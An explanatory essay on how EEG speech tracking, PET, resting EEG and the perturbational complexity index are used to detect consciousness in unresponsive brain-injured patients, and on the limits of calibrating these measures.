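Tests of phrase tracking use speech with a steady rhythm. If a voice reads one syllable every 300 milliseconds without pauses, and every four syllables make a phrase, a new phrase begins every 1.2 seconds. An EEG rhythm that matches the syllables could simply follow the sound. But if nothing in the sound recurs every 1.2 seconds, a rhythm at that rate suggests that the brain is grouping the syllables into phrases. Aubinet and colleagues report that Gui and colleagues found weaker responses to phrases and sentences in minimally conscious patients than in healthy people, and no such responses in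 unresponsive patients.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Language Abilities Correlate With Diagnosis and Prognosis*, suspected that natural speech was too difficult for many injured brains, so they instead played almost 40 minutes of four-syllable chunks to 45 patients and 22 healthy people. EEG showed that the brain tracked the chunks in eight of 21 unresponsive patients (38%), eight of 24 minimally conscious patients (33%) and 18 of the healthy people (82%).

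The simplification may also have changed what the test measures. In one of the three versions, the first three syllables stayed much the same while the fourth kept changing, so even a listener who did not know the language could pick up the pattern. Cells in the auditory cortex respond less to repeated sounds and more to new ones, and researchers have recorded this effect in rats. Tracking in this version correlated most strongly with recovery (r = 0.65) but did not differ significantly between patients and healthy people. This tracking may show that a brain can detect regularities in sound without showing that the patient has kept any language.

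A year later, 11 of the 16 patients who tracked the chunks had a good outcome, compared with 10 of the 29 who did not. Most of the difference came from the unresponsive patients, among whom six of the eight who tracked the chunks had a good outcome, compared with two of the other 13. That makes 21 good outcomes among all 45 patients, but another analysis in the same paper counts 14, so the link with recovery is uncertain until someone explains the discrepancy.

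Xu and colleagues argue that grouping syllables requires attention, and that tracking may therefore reflect some remaining consciousness. They also rely on "first-order" theories, which hold that activity in the sensory areas is enough for experience. Other theories require more, such as the brain making the information widely available for reasoning and action. On those theories, the same recording would be much weaker evidence of consciousness.

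Brain responses to language also don't always match behavioural signs of awareness. Ferraro, Nigri and colleagues (2020), in *Preservation of Language Processing and Auditory Performance*, scanned 11 patients while they listened to pairs of real and made-up words. In a man with a vegetative diagnosis, scanned 21 years after a head injury, areas on the left side of the brain responded more strongly to pairs with made-up words. The two minimally conscious "plus" patients had the same pattern, but three of the five "minus" patients had no detectable response to the words.

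All three "minus" patients could follow a moving target with their eyes. Two had severe damage to a language area in the left temporal lobe, and the third had badly impaired hearing pathways in the brainstem. If following a target is a sign of awareness, these patients were aware even though their brains showed no response to words. The vegetative man's result is less secure because the team did not correct for the thousands of comparisons in the scans, which makes false positives more likely.

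The simplest brain responses to speech are the least informative about consciousness. In *Low-level language processing in brain-injured patients*, Jain, Conte and colleagues (2023) played patients a passage from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and compared their EEG responses to different kinds of speech sound, such as vowels and nasals. The responses differed between kinds of sound in all 24 patients, including those with a vegetative diagnosis, so the presence of this effect cannot separate conscious patients from unconscious ones. However, patients who could follow commands, in behaviour or in brain activity, tended to have an earlier response on both sides of the head.

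Researchers now use the term "covert cortical processing" when speech or music activates higher areas of the cortex in a patient whose behaviour shows no sign of language. Aubinet and colleagues estimate that this occurs in about a third of unresponsive patients. An older name, "higher-order cortex motor dissociation", suggests that the patient's only problem is with movement. The newer name is better because it describes only what examiners can observe, whereas "covert consciousness" would imply that the patient is conscious, which the test does not establish.

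### The cortex at rest

A PET scan of glucose use or a resting EEG doesn't require the patient to hear anything. Minimally conscious patients tend to use more glucose in the frontal and parietal cortex than unresponsive ones, and acutely locked-in patients have normal metabolism throughout the cortex. Aubinet and colleagues describe research by Aurore Thibaut's team in which only 12% of all patients with disorders of consciousness were unresponsive at the bedside and also had low frontal and parietal metabolism. Unresponsive patients with preserved metabolism had better outcomes.

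The review calls the 12% "true" unresponsive patients, which assumes that the scan is right whenever it disagrees with the bedside examination. A small difference in glucose uptake between two people means little, because the measured values also vary with body weight and blood sugar. In the study by Ferraro and colleagues, for example, the vegetative man's brain took up slightly more glucose than that of one "plus" patient.

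Resting EEG is cheaper and portable. Slow delta waves, at fewer than four cycles a second, dominate the recordings of many unresponsive patients, while minimally conscious patients keep more of the faster rhythms. One of these is alpha, at about 8 to 13 cycles a second, which is strongest at the back of the head when a healthy person rests with their eyes closed. Many locked-in patients have a normal or nearly normal alpha rhythm, so alpha in a motionless patient may suggest wakefulness, but it does not prove it.

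Some patients with damage to the pons and midbrain have an alpha rhythm even though they are comatose, a condition called alpha coma. An alpha rhythm in an unresponsive patient after a brainstem stroke is therefore compatible with both total locked-in syndrome and coma, and treating it as proof of consciousness can be a serious mistake.

Neurologists try to distinguish alpha coma from locked-in syndrome by lifting the patient's eyelids, making a noise or pinching the skin, since normal alpha rhythm weakens when a person opens their eyes or pays attention. But the rhythm can react in a brainstem coma, and Gütling and colleagues reported in 1996 that it did not react in some locked-in patients. They concluded that an unreactive rhythm is not reliable evidence of unconsciousness. Some patients in older reports of alpha coma may have been awake, because doctors had diagnosed the coma from a lack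 of behaviour.

Patients can also be aware despite an abnormal EEG. Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues, in *Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index*, describe minimally conscious patients with mostly delta waves and very little alpha. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* (2026) makes the related point that similar brain activity may occur with and without consciousness, so it suggests disturbing the brain and measuring the response.

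### The perturbational complexity index

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) measures how complicated the cortex's response to a magnetic pulse is. Casali (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, introduced it with colleagues in Milan, Liège and Wisconsin. They started from the idea that every experience is both unified and different from countless others. If so, a brain that supports experience should have areas that influence one another without all doing the same thing. The measurement has five steps:

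1. A researcher holds a coil against the patient's head and passes a very brief current through it, of about 5,000 amperes according to Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*. The changing magnetic field passes through the skull and makes nerve cells fire in a small area of cortex near the coil.
2. Sixty electrodes record the EEG for the next 300 milliseconds. The researcher repeats the pulse every two seconds or so, usually more than 100 times, and averages the responses. Masking noise in the patient's ears covers the click of the coil, which would otherwise produce a response of its own.
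3. Software estimates which parts of the cortex the signals came from. It then makes a grid of places and moments, and writes 1 wherever the pulse caused statistically significant activity and 0 everywhere else.
4. An algorithm similar to those that shrink computer files compresses the grid, and counts how many distinct pieces it needs to describe it.
5. The researcher divides this count by roughly the number of pieces that a random grid with the same proportion of 1s would need.

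The formula is PCI = c × log₂L ÷ (L × H), where c is the number of pieces and L is the number of entries in the grid. H equals −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the proportion of 1s. Without the division by H, a larger response could score higher merely because it contained a more even mixture of 1s and 0s.

For example, the strings 0101010101010101 and 0110100011100101 both contain eight 1s and eight 0s. The algorithm reads from left to right and begins a new piece whenever it meets a sequence that it cannot copy from earlier in the string. It divides the first string into three pieces (0, 1, and a remainder that repeats what came before) and the second into seven (0, 1, 10, 100, 0111, 0010 and 1).

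PCI can be low for two reasons. If the pulse affects only the area under the coil, nearly all of the grid contains simple patterns. If it sets off one large wave in which most of the cortex does the same thing, the grid is full of 1s but still easy to compress. Casali and colleagues saw both in a sleeping volunteer. A moderate pulse produced a brief local response and a stronger one produced a wave across the cortex, but PCI was just above 0.2 both times, compared with 0.51 when the volunteer was awake.

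In *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain*, Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues (2018) attribute low complexity in unresponsive patients to cells that briefly fall silent after receiving a signal, as cells do in deep sleep. This silence stops one area from affecting the next. The explanation fits what happens when the cortex loses its input from the brainstem.

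Researchers can also compress an ordinary resting EEG, recorded without a pulse. Random noise is the hardest signal to compress, so a noisy recording can look complex. PCI is less vulnerable to noise because it counts only activity that reliably follows the pulse. In *Altered brain dynamics index levels of arousal in complete locked-in syndrome*, Zilio, Gomez-Pilar and colleagues measured resting EEG complexity in people with motor neuron disease who had no remaining movement. Complexity tended to be low and varied greatly, both between patients and within the same patient. This fits the idea that these patients drift in and out of alertness.

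### From healthy volunteers to silent patients

In 2013 Casali and colleagues measured PCI in 32 healthy volunteers and 20 patients with brain injuries.

| Group | Range of PCI |
|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 0.44–0.67 |
| Healthy, in deep sleep or under midazolam, xenon or propofol | 0.12–0.31 |
| Locked-in syndrome (2 patients) | 0.51–0.62 |
| Emerged from the minimally conscious state (6 patients) | 0.37–0.52 |
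| Minimally conscious state (6 patients) | 0.32–0.49 |
| Unresponsive wakefulness syndrome (6 patients) | 0.19–0.31 |

The two locked-in patients scored as high as healthy people, as expected if PCI tracks consciousness rather than movement. Both could communicate with their eyes, so they were known to be conscious without the index. The patients who had emerged from the minimally conscious state scored lower, although many of them could communicate too. A lower score may partly reflect the extent of damage to the cortex, so it would be rash to treat PCI as a scale of how much someone experiences.

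The gap between the highest unresponsive score and the lowest minimally conscious one was only 0.01, and the researchers had no separate group on which to check a threshold. Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, improved on this by first testing 150 people who could say, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been experiencing anything. They included healthy people and patients with brain injuries. Some were awake, some were dreaming or under ketamine, and some reported after deep sleep or anaesthesia that they had experienced nothing.

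A threshold of 0.31 separated the conscious conditions from the unconscious ones without error. The team had chosen the threshold to fit these 150 people, so it may be slightly less accurate in others. They then applied it to patients who could not communicate and classed 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients (94.7%) as having a capacity for consciousness. By contrast, tests based on spoken commands miss most patients who can visibly follow a command.

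Of the 43 unresponsive patients, 13 had no measurable response to the pulse, 21 had a simple one, and nine scored above the threshold. Casarotto and colleagues concluded that these nine may have a capacity for consciousness that their behaviour does not express. "Capacity" is the right word, because the index shows that the cortex can interact in a complex way but does not show what, if anything, the patient is experiencing.

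Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, repeated the study in Moscow with 24 patients and the same threshold. Eleven of 12 minimally conscious patients and four of 11 unresponsive patients scored above it. Silvia Casarotto helped to analyse the data, so the replication was not wholly independent, but she and her fellow analyst did not know the patients' diagnoses.

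Across both studies, 13 of 54 unresponsive patients (24%) had high scores. If the test wrongly gave high scores to 5% of unconscious patients, such errors would account for only about three of the 13. Examiners may also have missed behavioural signs in some of the 13, though this is less likely in the four cases from Sinitsyn's team, which had examined every patient five times.

Sinitsyn and colleagues also found no significant difference in PCI between "plus" and "minus" patients, and report that the 2016 study found none either. Their own sample had only eight "plus" and four "minus" patients, so they could have missed a real difference. But if PCI depended mainly on language, most "minus" patients should have fallen below the threshold, and only one patient across both groups did.

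A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. A pulse aimed at dead or badly damaged cortex may produce no response even if the rest of the brain works well. Researchers therefore use an MRI scan to aim at healthy tissue, try several places and keep the highest score. In Moscow, half of the patients had only one usable site or became too tired for a second, so some of their scores may be too low. However, trying more sites gives an unconscious patient more chances of a falsely high score.

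In the American guideline review *Comprehensive systematic review update summary*, Giacino, Katz and colleagues (2018) found no diagnostic procedure supported by moderate or strong evidence. They judged it only "possible" that PCI can distinguish minimally conscious from unresponsive patients. The Moscow study has since added some support, but its sessions took up to three hours and needed equipment that few hospitals have.

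### The calibration problem

Researchers calibrate each of these measures on people whose state they think they already know. For PET and resting EEG, these are usually patients whom examiners have classified by behaviour, so the examiners' mistakes may carry over into the measures. For PCI, they are people who can report whether they had any experience. To apply the PCI threshold to a patient who can't report this, a doctor has to assume that the same marker goes with experience in that patient's brain.

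The best reply comes from people who have experiences while cut off from their surroundings. Dreamers and people under a full anaesthetic dose of ketamine don't answer questions, yet many people wake from ketamine describing vivid dreams or hallucinations. PCI stays high in both states but falls with other anaesthetics. *Sensory modality defines the relation between EEG Lempel–Ziv diversity and meaningfulness* notes that researchers have used this to argue that PCI is a specific marker of subjective experience. It at least shows that PCI measures more than responsiveness, the point that matters most for a paralysed patient.

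This is weaker evidence that PCI tracks experience itself, because the cortex is also in a more active state during dreaming sleep and under ketamine than during deep sleep or under propofol. PCI could track that general state, which usually comes with experience but might occur without it. A better test compares people in the same state who did and did not have an experience. Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues (2025), in *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures*, point out that few studies have done this, although people sometimes report dreams after deep sleep and general anaesthesia.

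Jaakko Nieminen and colleagues made such a comparison in 2016 by repeatedly waking people from non-REM sleep. The magnetic pulses given before each waking produced a larger slow wave and a shorter coordinated response when the sleeper reported no experience than when the sleeper reported one. This supports the link between experience and the brain's response to a pulse, though it doesn't test the threshold of 0.31.

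Memory causes another difficulty. The "unconscious" people in the 2016 group were those who reported no experience when they woke. Anyone who had an experience and immediately forgot it would have been wrongly included, making the threshold too high. In the 2013 study, the researchers counted people under anaesthesia as unconscious because they did not respond to shaking or pain, which leaves even more room for unnoticed dreams. A score below 0.31 is good evidence that a healthy person will remember nothing, but weaker evidence that they experienced nothing, and this difference matters when a patient is in pain.

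Severe brain damage may also make the marker unreliable as a sign of experience. A small area of healthy cortex might support some faint feeling without producing a complex response across the brain. If Devor and Baron are right that raw sentience arises in the brainstem, a patient could have it even if the cortex scores zero, because the magnetic pulse hardly reaches below the brain's surface. Adding more healthy volunteers to the comparison group cannot test either possibility.

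People with global aphasia would be the obvious group to add. They are plainly conscious, but Casarotto and colleagues needed people who could report their experiences, which excludes anyone with too little language. If people with global aphasia also scored above 0.31, doctors could use the threshold more confidently in patients who are both aphasic and paralysed. A left-hemisphere stroke would create some technical problems, but researchers could aim the pulse at the undamaged side.

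Patients who recover provide another check. Sinitsyn's team had six-month results for three unresponsive patients with high scores. One became minimally conscious and two did not improve. As with the EEG tests of command-following, even if every high-scoring patient recovered, this would not show that they were conscious when tested. A memory from the day of the test would be more convincing. Researchers could play each patient a different unusual story during the session and ask those who recover to pick it out from several others. Remembering the story in detail would be strong evidence that the patient was conscious at the time, though many conscious patients would forget it.

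The calibration problem is less serious when a stroke has damaged only the brainstem. The patient's cortex may then be almost the same as a healthy volunteer's, so it is a small assumption that a high score means the same thing in both. When a cardiac arrest has damaged cells throughout the cortex, the patient's brain may be unlike any in the comparison group, which makes both high and low scores much harder to interpret.
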